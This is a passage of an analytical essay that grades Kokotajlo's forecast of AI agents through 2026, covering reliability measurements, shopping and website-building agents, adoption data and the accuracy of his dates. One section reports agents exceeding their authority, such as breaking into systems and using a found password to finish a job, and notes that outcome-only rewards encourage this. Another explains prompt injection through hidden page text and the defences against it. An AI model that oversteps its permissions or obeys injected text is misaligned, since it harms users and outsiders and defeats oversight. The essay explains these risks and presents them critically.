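Running a task repeatedly is one way to tell the explanations apart. If the failure rate is constant, four runs of a 10-minute task carry the same risk of failure as one run of a 40-minute task. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, even if some tasks are harder than others. It should be less than a quarter if agents become less likely to fail as they go on. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, averaged over METR's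 models. This suggests that failure rates rise during a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded.

Zhao's own, more careful analysis supports the same conclusion for the best models in METR's original data. The result is less clear in the newer data, where none of the ten best models showed a definite effect when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, but long tasks might be harder from the start. To find out, researchers would need to stop the same task at several points and see how often agents had already failed.

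The gap shows that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete it. An agent that completes half of the five-hour tasks may still fail on a half-hour task that looks easy, and the 83% agreement between attempts suggests that retrying will often not help.

The gap also makes very high reliability hard to estimate. Under a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would have a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR's type of curve, drawn through the model's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and Ord describes 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. If doing a task "OK all the time" means succeeding 99 times out of 100, METR's tests can't show how long a task the best agents can handle.

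### How dependable agents are in 2026

In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates were within the margin of error of the old ones. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

The horizons have continued to grow quickly. METR's figures are 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long. These are 50% horizons, so an agent fails half the time on tasks of the stated length.

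In some ways, the tasks probably make agents look more capable than they are. Ord points out that a program can score all of METR's original tasks, and RL works best on tasks of that kind. The tasks don't require an agent to deal with other agents, and they place few limits on its resources. Shopping for somebody, by contrast, involves strangers' websites and someone else's money, and it doesn't produce an automatic score.

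OpenAI's experience with its own agents gives some idea of how agents perform in ordinary work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to the website Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. A success rate that counts those tasks is a poor guide to how well an agent would do unattended. However, the intervention figure comes from OpenAI's own staff and tasks, and it doesn't show whether people gave a one-word answer or spent an hour on repairs.

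A single success rate doesn't measure everything users care about. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency, predictability and robustness as separate parts of reliability, and compares them with ideas from safety-critical engineering. For a shopping agent, consistency would mean that the same request leads to an equally good purchase on Monday and Tuesday. Predictability would mean the user can tell in advance which purchases are likely to go wrong, perhaps because the agent says when it is unsure. Robustness would mean that asking for a "flash drive" instead of a "USB stick" doesn't change the result.

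These properties can matter more than the success rate. A user can safely rely on an agent that fails on 20% of requests if it stops and asks for help on those requests. An agent that fails on only 5% but always reports success is harder to use, because the user has to check every purchase.

Kokotajlo's second claim was therefore right about the agents of 2024 and partly right about later ones. The best agents of 2026 can do many short software tasks nearly every time, which those of 2024 could not. On long tasks, the 2026 agents still produce impressive results much more often than dependable ones.

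### Competent agents that exceed their instructions

Kokotajlo underrated the risk of agents exceeding their authority. In his entry for 2024, AIs "just make dumb mistakes", and when one pursues the wrong goal, people soon notice and correct it. During 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which capable agents had done things nobody had authorised, including breaking into computer systems outside their assigned tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

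These agents had kept track of their work. They also kept going when they met an obstacle, which the agents of 2023 had been bad at. Suppose an office asks an agent to compare the prices of 12 suppliers, and one price list requires a login. A weak agent gives up or invents a price. A more capable one might find an employee's saved password, use it, and deliver a correct and complete comparison. A test that checks only the result would count that run as a success.

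Training can encourage agents to get around limits. If the reward depends only on whether the job gets done, an agent that stops at a limit gets nothing, while one that gets around it and finishes the job gets the full reward. Developers can penalize agents for crossing a limit, but only if they thought of the limit beforehand and their tests detect the crossing.

In the forecast's entry for 2025, researchers set up artificial situations in which AIs lie about dangerous designs or press a button to kill all humans. People in the story mostly dismiss these results because other artificial situations produce the opposite behaviour. The story describes nothing like a working agent that causes trouble for outsiders while doing its job.

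Correcting such an agent is also harder than correcting Kokotajlo's stalling chatbot, which wasted only a little of its users' time. Retraining an agent after it has opened someone else's files doesn't undo what it did. Testing may also miss the problem. If an agent exceeds its instructions in one run out of 1,000, a test of 500 runs will more likely than not find no incidents, but a company that starts 10,000 runs a day should expect about ten daily.

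## Assistants that shop, browse and build websites

By late 2026, people could buy assistants that attempt both errands in Kokotajlo's entry for 2022. Some search for a USB stick, choose one and pay for it. Others build a website from a professor's files and put it online. Kokotajlo told Collier that 2026 was "the year of the AI assistant". Website building supports that claim fairly well, but shopping supports it less, because few people let an assistant pay and some shops block assistants.

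### Two ways for an agent to buy something

A computer-use agent operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. It is an agent loop with pictures in its history. To buy a USB stick, it works like this:

1. The program takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to the model with the user's request. It may add the page's accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, links and boxes that exists mainly for blind users' screen readers.

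2. The model replies with an action. It might click 812 pixels from the left of the screen and 440 from the top, or type "64 GB USB-C".

3. The program carries out the action, waits for the page to change and takes another screenshot.

4. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the program reaches its limit on steps.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement in OSWorld, a widely used test of desktop agents. A script then inspects the computer to see whether the agent completed the task.

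The method works on any website that a person can use, and the shop doesn't have to do anything. But the agent has to work with pages designed for people. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) mentions AppAgent, a smartphone agent that could identify the right button and still miss it because it got the position slightly wrong.

The other way to buy is through a commerce protocol, a set of rules that lets the agent's program exchange messages with the shop's. In simplified form, the agent sends a product code, a quantity and an address. The shop replies with the total, the agent authorises the payment, and the shop sends an order number. The agent doesn't have to click any buttons, and the price arrives as a labelled number, so the agent can't confuse it with last month's price. But the model still has to choose the right stick, and it can buy only from shops that support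 the protocol.

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts agents' orders placed through shops' ordinary pages and those placed through protocols. Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops, so it can observe how their customers pay. In the week of 7 September, 15% of agents' orders on its network went through ordinary pages. By the week of 23 November, 80% did. Most of the change probably came from Muse, a Meta assistant that uses ordinary pages. Muse first appeared on Forter's network in late September and placed 53% of agents' orders there in the last week of November. The shares could be quite different at shops that don't use Forter.

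### From Operator to Muse

Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser. OpenAI released its next attempt, ChatGPT agent, that July with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia. According to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, such agents struggled to find many users. The organisation was grading its own forecast, but this judgment doesn't favour Kokotajlo's 2021 story.

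Some products in late 2025 did less but were easier to use. Observer's *How A.I. Is Changing Black Friday Shopping Forever* (2025) describes a checkout inside ChatGPT for products from Etsy and some Shopify merchants. Amazon's assistant could buy an item automatically once its price fell within a budget the customer set. In TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* (2025), a Gartner analyst still called the people who let agents fill their shopping carts "a very niche number of consumers".

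Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. It handles email, calendars and restaurant bookings as well as shopping, so it is close to the general assistant that Kokotajlo imagined, with a "smart buyer" as one of its skills. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) describes the 2026 holiday season as the first in which assistants that can find deals and complete purchases were widely available. Many of these assistants pay through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. Konrad (2026) reports in *Data* that Link served about 200 agents by October.

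Muse can buy a USB stick from start to finish on a shopping site that allows it. It fills in the forms and pays with a single-use card number from Link, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Meta says Muse asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. These presumably include most payments. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). A USB stick costs well under $50, so even the lowest cap would allow the purchase while limiting the loss from a mistake.

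An agent may complete a checkout and still buy the wrong thing. Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair-styling device, and only 57% of the purchases suited the user's needs, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). Agents would probably do better on Kokotajlo's errand, since a USB stick takes less judgment to choose than any of these products. But a person would expect a friend to choose a suitable laptop more than 57% of the time.

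### How much people use them

Agent shopping grew from almost nothing during 2026. Forter reports 197 times as many agent orders around Black Friday and Cyber Monday as in the previous year's peak season. It gives no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 100 orders to 19,700 or from 10,000 to 1.97 million.

ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that agents placed orders worth about $20 million through Stripe's Link from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion of payments in the same period a year earlier, 2,000 times as much. Link carries only some of the agent purchases that go through Stripe, so the gap between all agent purchases and total payments on Stripe is smaller. Muse alone had more than 10 million active users in November. At Forter's average of $218 per agent order, $20 million is about 92,000 orders, or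 fewer than one for every 100 of those users.

Counts from other companies are also low:

- The consulting firm Bain estimated that agents made 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions and accounted for 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP.

- Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found agent orders at 55% of the retailers it studied, but they made up well under 1% of purchases, as COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports.

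- At Uber, agents placed about 500 of roughly 320 million rides and orders in the last week of October, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

Bain's two percentages imply that the average agent purchase is worth half as much as an ordinary one, while on Forter's network it is worth more than twice as much. The mix of purchases may explain part of the difference. Travel made up more than 40% of agents' spending through Link in one week of November, and a flight costs far more than a takeaway meal.

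Black Friday was a disappointing test for agents. Their spending through Link was 95% higher than on the previous Friday, but Adobe estimated that all US online retail spending rose from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion between the same two days, according to COINTURK. If Link's figures are typical, agents' share of spending fell by more than 40% on the day when people had most reason to want help. Travel also explains part of the drop, because Black Friday is mainly about goods.

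News reports about AI and shopping give much larger numbers, but most of them don't measure purchases made by agents. Adobe found that visitors who reached American shops from an AI service on Cyber Monday were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) explains that Adobe counts people who clicked a link in a chatbot, which doesn't show whether an agent made the purchase. Another company, Quantum Metric, found that visitors from AI services bought something on 3.01% of visits, compared with an average of 3.82%. The commerce analyst Andrew Lipsman told Marketplace that most people who use AI for shopping look for products and track deals with it, then click "buy" themselves.

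Surveys suggest that many people don't want to go further yet. In one by the identity-management company Okta, 67% said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed, Digiday reports. But 62% of early adopters said they would allow it. Stripe's data show that more than half of those who had bought something through an agent later did so again, according to Inc. Russia. This suggests that the agents are good enough for some regular customers, but early adopters are easier to please than most people, so others might not come back.

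### Shops and banks that keep agents out

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse assistant in September 2026, less than two weeks after Muse launched (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Customers who sent Muse to Amazon's website got a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions of use. Amazon had asked Meta to exclude its site from the service. It objected that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and could access and keep customers' information. When Meta announced Muse, it said the assistant can use people's passwords without seeing them and can't see their payment methods. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

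Amazon also has commercial reasons to do this. It sells its own assistant, whose Buy for Me feature shops on other companies' websites. Amazon says the feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Retailers earn much higher margins on advertising than on goods, as Marketplace points out, and an agent is less likely than a person to buy on impulse after seeing a banner. Amazon has also taken action against Perplexity's Comet, a browser that can shop for its users. A court ruling weakened Amazon's position under federal anti-hacking law, but Digital Trends notes that Amazon may still be able to argue that such agents break its terms of service.

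JPMorgan Chase has banned outside agents from logging into accounts with customers' passwords, and in November Wells Fargo introduced terms that make customers responsible for what their authorised agents do, according to Inc. Russia.

Kokotajlo expected distraction to hold assistants back, but Muse could be perfectly focused and still fail to buy a USB stick from Amazon. A larger model wouldn't solve this. More training would help only if the agent learned to disguise itself as a person, which would strengthen Amazon's complaint.

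### Prompt injection

A model receives the user's request and the text of a web page in the same input, so it can wrongly treat a sentence on the page as an instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, someone puts such a sentence there on purpose.

Suppose a dishonest seller adds a line to a product description, in white letters on a white background, instructing shopping assistants to choose this USB stick without comparing other shops. A person wouldn't notice the line, but an agent that reads the page's text would receive it and might obey. An attacker who doesn't run the shop could put such an instruction in a customer review or an email. The attacker could also try to cause something worse than a bad purchase, such as getting the agent to copy a private message into a form.

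Developers train models to ignore such text, and they add filters to catch it. These measures reduce successful attacks, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings and put the most effective one on thousands of pages. If agents open a million hostile pages and resist 99.9% of them, 1,000 attacks still succeed. Ordinary errors are easier to tolerate than attacks, because an attacker chooses the mistake that benefits them most, while an agent that misreads one price in 1,000 will sometimes overpay and sometimes miss a bargain.

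Companies therefore limit the damage that a deceived agent can do. A thief can't use a single-use card after the purchase. If passwords are kept out of the model's input, a hostile page can't make the model repeat them, although it might still get the agent to log in somewhere and use an account. Meta has a second agent, Sentinel, approve anything that Muse sends online, which should help if the same text doesn't also deceive Sentinel.

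The ten-line smart buyer would be safer in some ways than a general assistant. A hostile review could influence which stick it chooses, but ordinary code enforces the budget, and no text on a page could make the program send an email because it has no function for that. Muse has access to a user's email, calendar and money. The flexibility that lets an agent loop handle surprises also gives an attacker more options.

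The simplest protection is to ask the user before every payment. This takes the user some time, and it works only if the user can recognise a bad purchase. A user who sees only the item and the price can't tell that the agent skipped the comparison. It is also unclear who should pay when the protection fails. *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders* (Pincovski, 2026) reports that 31% of 2,000 American adults surveyed by Spreedly, a payments company, didn't know who is responsible when an AI purchase goes wrong.

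### Longer jobs on a computer

Agents have become good at computer tasks that take a person a few minutes, such as buying a USB stick. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a checked version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses by reading the company's guide, finding the receipts in an email account, matching them to bank records and filling in an old-fashioned web form. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user.

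The best agent in the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of these jobs. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Most of this 52-point difference comes from a different way of scoring.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Where the score comes from | The June paper | OpenAI's launch announcement |
| Tasks | All 108 | Only those that work without internet access |
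| Version of the test | 24 June | 8 August |
| Jobs fully completed | 20.6% | No figure given |
| Partial score | 54.8% | 72.6% |

Each job has about 27 checks on average. An agent completes a job only if it meets all the requirements, while the partial score gives it credit for each check it passes. An expense claim with the right receipts and account codes but the wrong total would earn most of the partial credit, even though an accounts department would reject it.

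We can't tell from the partial score how many jobs an agent finished. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% overall, and if its finished jobs earned full marks, the unfinished ones must have averaged about 43%. In the same paper, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer of the jobs (13.0% against 18.2%). Astra scored 72.6%, so it completed at most 72.6% of its jobs, and probably a good deal fewer.

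The fairest comparison for Astra is with other models on the same subset, for which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. Progress since June therefore seems real, but much smaller than the two headline figures suggest. Astra was also faster, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

*OSWorld 2.0* found that agents failed because they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result, and rarely because they couldn't click or write code. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing their own mistakes. This behavior is close to what Kokotajlo meant by "distracted", two years after he expected it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed at most about a quarter of the jobs that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison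 completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per completed job, which is more than most employers pay for an hour and a half of office work. The test is easier than real life in one way, because its websites are private copies that don't block automated visitors.

Some agents did harm while making progress. One was asked to put a software project on GitLab, a site for sharing code, and published a secret key from one of the project's files.

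### The professor's website

Kokotajlo's second errand, building a website, suits agents better. The user gives an agent a folder with a photograph, a CV and some papers. The agent reads the files, writes the pages and opens them in a browser. It looks at screenshots, follows the links and fixes what doesn't work. A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex can do this on the user's computer. OpenAI also offers Sites, a ChatGPT feature in which Astra builds a website from a prompt and hosts it, so the user doesn't need to know how to run a web server.

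The professor still has to read the result. The agent might list a paper as published when a journal is still considering it, or copy a home telephone number from the CV onto the front page. No automatic test catches these mistakes, because the page still works. If the site has to appear under the university's address, someone also needs permission to put it there. The professor may also dislike the site and ask for changes. In August 2026, the AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) looked at visual novels (simple story games) that people were selling as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspected that most had taken human revision beyond a one-paragraph prompt. Websites that look good enough to advertise a product may have had similar help.

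In practice, agents succeed at building websites much more often than at shopping for users, probably partly because they can check a website sooner. An agent can check most of a website in seconds by opening the page and clicking the links, but it can't check a purchase until the parcel arrives. As with other code, quick checks also make training easier.

Mistakes in a draft website also do little harm. The professor can fix an ugly menu with a second request that takes a minute, and nobody else sees it. A wrong purchase costs money and requires a trip to the post office. Once the site is online, mistakes can do more harm, because other people may copy a private telephone number before the professor removes it.

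Finally, the internet is full of examples of how to build websites. Any browser can display the code behind a web page, and programmers have published millions of projects with a record of each change. Shopping records that include every click and the reason for it are much rarer, and companies that have them don't usually publish them. Developers can build imitation shops for training, but these don't include sellers who invent new tricks.

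Nobody has measured how much each difference matters. Another, simpler difference is that the only people who lose money when an agent builds a website are some web designers, and they can't block the agent.

### Serious economic tasks

Programming is the best candidate for the "serious economic tasks" in Kokotajlo's entry for 2026. By September 2025, Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $500 million and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months, according to Anthropic figures that AI Futures Project quotes. Companies would be unlikely to keep spending that much on a tool that was useful only for demonstrations.

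It is harder to show how much more software people get as a result. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Someone still has to decide what to build, review it and persuade people to use it. A 30% rise would be large compared with the effect of most new tools, though some of the extra releases may be programs that nobody needed.

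Evidence from large companies looks similar. In the survey McKinsey published in August 2026, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. That gives no sign that the additional agents had started to pay for themselves, though a flat share could hide larger gains at firms that were already benefiting, and new projects often cost money before they save any.

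Planned Obsolescence predicted in January that by the end of the year AI could probably organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, the food and the cake. In August the author couldn't tell whether this was possible. Each part seemed achievable, but there were no clear examples of an agent organising a whole party. A wedding for 100 guests was still far off, which the author attributed to agents' weak reliability and judgment.

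The 2026 entry begins with the claim that the age of the AI assistant has "finally dawned". A reasonable threshold for this is that an ordinary user can hand over an errand, approve it at most once, and get a result about as good as a competent person's. People would also have to do this often enough for shops and employers to notice. Coding agents easily meet the second condition, and they meet the first for small jobs such as a professor's website. Shopping agents can complete a purchase, but if Visa's 57% is typical, they don't yet choose well enough. At Uber, they would have to become thousands of times more common before most drivers had encountered one.

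## Whether the forecast's dates were right

Kokotajlo gave a year for each step from the first bureaucracies to the useful assistant. Most of these dates are right to within about a year if one working system is enough to count a step as reached. Fewer are right if many people must be using the product, and fewer still if it must be dependable.

### Three things that "it works" can mean

A first working example exists once a system has done the task in a way others can examine. A product is in common use once so many people rely on it that shops or employers notice. It is dependable once a user can give it the task and expect a good result nearly every time.

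An assistant can gain an ability years before it is reliable and widely used. Amazon's assistant could buy things by late 2025, but a year later shopping agents were still rarely used and often chose badly. Shopping assistants therefore arrived in 2025 only if arrival means being able to buy things, rather than choosing well and being widely used.

Kokotajlo's wording in *What 2026 looks like* often shows whether he meant a first example, dependable performance or common use. He wrote that libraries "start to develop" in 2022, which needs only a first example. The 2024 complaint that developers can't get systems to do "OK all the time" is about dependability. For 2026, he described common use, with assistants providing "lucrative services" and hundreds of millions of people regularly talking to chatbots, mostly for help. One of his sample requests is an order for toothpaste and an air purifier.

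The table sets out the dates for each claim. A dash means that the event doesn't apply.

| Claim and forecast year | First working example | Common use | Dependable | Was the date right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt libraries and bureaucracies, 2022 | Chains by 2021; LangChain in October 2022 | 2023, among programmers | – | Yes for libraries; bureaucracies came earlier |
| Many apps, most of which fail, 2023 | AutoGPT, March 2023 | Many people tried it in 2023 | No | Yes, for programs that work alone |
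| Some of these apps start to work, 2024 | Coding agents, 2024 | Coding agents, 2025 | Short software tasks, by 2026 | Yes for first examples; too early for common use |
| Notes-to-self that wander, 2024 | ReAct, 2022; o1, September 2024 | Reasoning models, 2025 | Not on long tasks | The notes came early; the wandering lasted past 2024 |
| Expert-level Diplomacy, 2025 | Cicero, 2022 | Never | – | No, it came three years sooner |
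| Models run longer before answering, 2025 | o1, September 2024 | 2025 | – | Yes, to within months |
| Whole systems trained by RL, 2025 | Single agents by 2025; an orchestrator in 2026 | Single agents, 2025 | – | Yes for one agent; a year early for several |
| Serious economic work, 2026 | Programming, by 2025 | Programming, 2025 | Not on long tasks | Yes or slightly late for programming; too early if it must be dependable |
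| Buying a USB stick, 2026 | 2025, with limits | Not yet | No | Only if a working product is enough |
| Building a professor's website, 2026 | By 2025 | 2025 to 2026 | As a draft that the user checks | Yes, or slightly late |
| Assistants that play video games with the user, 2026 | Models finished games alone in 2026 | No | No | Only for the ability to play |

Kokotajlo imagined a companion that plays video games alongside the user, chats about the game and learns new games every month. Nothing like that is in common use, though general models have finished video games by themselves. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished a related game, Pokémon FireRed, in about 50 hours.

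Some of the forecast's dates were too late and others too early. Diplomacy came much sooner than he expected, and shopping is taking longer. His dates tend to be right or too late for claims that depend on researchers building one system, and too early for claims that depend on the public's habits. Programming fits neither group well, since programmers adopted agents about a year before his date for serious work.

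### How people judged the dates along the way

In November 2022, soon after Cicero appeared, a commenter on a forum thread about the program gave one of the first assessments of Kokotajlo's predictions for that year. The commenter thought he had been wrong about GPT-3 becoming obsolete, because a variant of it was still the best model that outside programmers could pay to use. Giant models that handle several kinds of data hadn't appeared either. But the commenter called the bureaucracy prediction "quite right", because much of the recent progress had come from writing better prompts and combining models. This judgment was about research, so it supports the date only for the first working examples. Kokotajlo claimed no more than that for 2022, since he also wrote that the apps wouldn't be very useful yet.

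The following month, a reader told Kokotajlo that his predictions for 2022 seemed slightly too optimistic and asked whether he should expect slower progress. Kokotajlo replied that there was almost no reason to use the original GPT-3 any more, but admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better. GPT-4 came out about three months later, so the error in timing was small. Another reader thought the story was late on start-ups, because many that Kokotajlo had placed in 2023 already existed in 2022. Kokotajlo had decided after ChatGPT's launch that events were "basically on trend".

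The most systematic grading of the forecast is Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (February 2025). He divided the entries for 2022 to 2024 into 35 claims and gave each a correctness score of 0, 1 or 2 and a difficulty score from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it).

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
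| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The bottom row of Spicer's table lists 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which doesn't match the yearly figures. A reader noticed this but mistakenly put the total at 37. The corrected columns add up to 35, the total Spicer gave. He reports an average correctness of 1.43, but the scores in the table average 1.34.

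Kokotajlo earned many of his points on claims that well-informed people would have found fairly ordinary in 2021, and lost points on bolder ones. Spicer multiplied each claim's correctness by its difficulty and got an average of 3.37. Dividing that by the average correctness score of 1.43 gives an average difficulty, weighted by correctness, of about 2.4. On Spicer's difficulty scale, 2 means that experts already agreed and 3 means speculative but on trend. Every claim he marked as wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

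Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, though Lifland didn't review every claim. Spicer treated the wandering notes and the failure to do tasks "OK all the time" as claims, but in the post he singles out neither as especially good or bad. The three claims he found most impressive concern the size, training cost and revenue of models. He thought Kokotajlo had done better on technical details than on effects on society, which is a mildly good sign for the agent claims. He also thought Kokotajlo had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

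Two months later, Scott Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, wrote "He got it all right", then listed exceptions, including the date for Diplomacy. Alexander was helping to write and publicise Kokotajlo's new scenario, so he wasn't a neutral judge. He also understated what AI could do in 2021, which made the forecast look a little more remarkable than it was. He wrote that with great effort an AI of that time could add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time, but GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic.

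Neither Spicer nor Alexander could grade the most important claims about agents, because the forecast placed both trained bureaucracies and useful assistants in mid-2025 or later. Spicer stopped at 2024, and Alexander noted that the period from mid-2025 onwards remained to be seen.

In 2026, when nearly all of the period covered by his story had passed, Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". Later in the interview he claimed more credit, saying he had predicted the transitions from text predictors to agents and roughly when each would happen. The two remarks are compatible if "roughly" allows a year or two either way.

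He told Collier he had predicted that good agents would start to appear in 2025, with their own computers, internet access and the ability to run for long periods. But in the 2021 text, the agents of 2025 play Diplomacy, and assistants that do errands arrive in 2026. Operator and Claude Code came out in 2025, so the date he remembered fits the first products better than the one he published, and accepting either date would give him two chances to be right.

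### Did interest in agents fall in 2024?

Kokotajlo also predicted that hype would build in 2022, be "insane" in 2023, begin to fade in 2024 and grow again in 2026. Hype about AI as a whole didn't fade, and Spicer listed this prediction among the claims that seemed furthest from the truth. In the same passage, Kokotajlo had written that by 2024 chatbots would already have reached most of the people who wanted them. He later told Collier that billions of people were using them, well above the hundreds of millions he had forecast for 2026.

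One of Spicer's readers disagreed, thinking the passage about fading hype was completely right. The reader didn't say why, but people may have become disappointed with agents while staying excited about chatbots.

The Rabbit R1, a box about half the size of a phone, was one of the two gadgets that disappointed most clearly in 2024. Its maker promised a "Large Action Model" that would carry out tasks for the user, according to SlashGear's *These May Be The Worst AI Devices Ever Made (According To Users)*. TechSpot's *Hyped Rabbit R1 AI device faces harsh criticism in first reviews* reports that Rabbit took 10,000 pre-orders after showing the device at CES, a consumer electronics fair. At launch that spring, it could connect to only four apps and didn't always work with those. Marques Brownlee, who reviews gadgets on YouTube, called it "barely reviewable". Digital Trends' *The Rabbit R1 is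 one of the worst gadgets I’ve ever reviewed* describes frequent crashes and wrong answers to basic questions.

Humane's AI Pin, a wearable assistant with a camera, a speaker and a laser projector instead of a screen, did even worse. GZERO Media's *Let’s pin it on technical problems* collects the early reviews. One pin overheated and shut down while a *New York Times* reviewer was using it, and Brownlee called the device the worst product he had ever reviewed. Meyer (2024), in *You don’t need an AI assistant in a box*, thought the R1 got a warmer reception partly because it cost $199, while the pin cost $699 plus $24 a month. Humane later withdrew the pin from sale, while Rabbit kept updating the R1.

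Much of this criticism had little to do with agents. Nover points out in *Who needs an AI device* that phones and laptops already meet most people's needs, and that few people want to wear technology apart from watches and headphones. A better agent wouldn't have improved the R1's battery or stopped the pin from overheating. Only the R1's trouble with its four apps fits Kokotajlo's forecast, because the R1 was supposed to act for the user and couldn't. The pre-orders are slight evidence against a fall in interest. They were worth about $2 million, which is small for a consumer product, but they show that some people still wanted an agent in early 2024, months after AutoGPT had disappointed its users.

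Developers showed no sign of losing interest in agents in 2024. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified and o1, and Anthropic released its first version of Claude that could operate a computer. The reputation of consumer products that claimed to act on their own probably fell that year, though.

That low point may have lasted into 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* that April. According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario placed the world's "first glimpse of AI agents" in the middle of the year, with advertisements for assistants that could order a burrito. The products did appear, a year earlier than in the 2021 story, but they struggled to attract users.

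Enthusiasm was much easier to find in 2026, at least among people who work with software. Willison quotes a January post by Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google. She had given Claude Code a three-paragraph description of a system her team had built the previous year, and it produced a version in an hour. She called it a toy version and said it wasn't perfect. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their timelines for powerful AI by about a year and a half in April. One reason Lifland gave was that coding agents had impressed people "in the real world." UX Tigers (2026), a website about product design, wrote in the middle of the year that long agent tasks had become more credible since January, but that agents hadn't yet proved they could do a week's work.

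The recovery predicted for 2026 looks right for programmers, although their interest may have kept growing since 2024 without a dip. Testing the whole curve would require the same measure for every year, such as the money agent start-ups raised or the answers to a repeated survey question. McKinsey's two figures for large firms' use of agents both come after the supposed dip. Reviews of two gadgets are too little evidence that interest in agents in general fell.

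### How much credit the dates deserve

New technologies often attract excitement, disappoint their first users and improve later. Someone who knew nothing about language models could have used that pattern to predict that early apps would fail and better ones would follow, but not that the failures would come in 2023 or how soon the better apps would arrive. Self-driving cars went through a similar disappointment and took much longer to recover.

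A vague definition of arrival makes a forecast's date more likely to be judged right by luck. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 was sure that useful assistants would arrive between 2023 and 2040 but thought all 18 years equally likely. A guess of 2026 would have had a 6% chance of being exactly right and a 17% chance of being right to within a year, so getting that close would deserve some credit. But suppose the first working example came in 2025, common use in 2027 and dependability in 2029. A judge who accepted any of the three as the arrival date, with a year's leeway, would have approved of every guess from 2024 to 2030. That is seven of the 18 years, or 39%, more than double the chance with a single arrival date.

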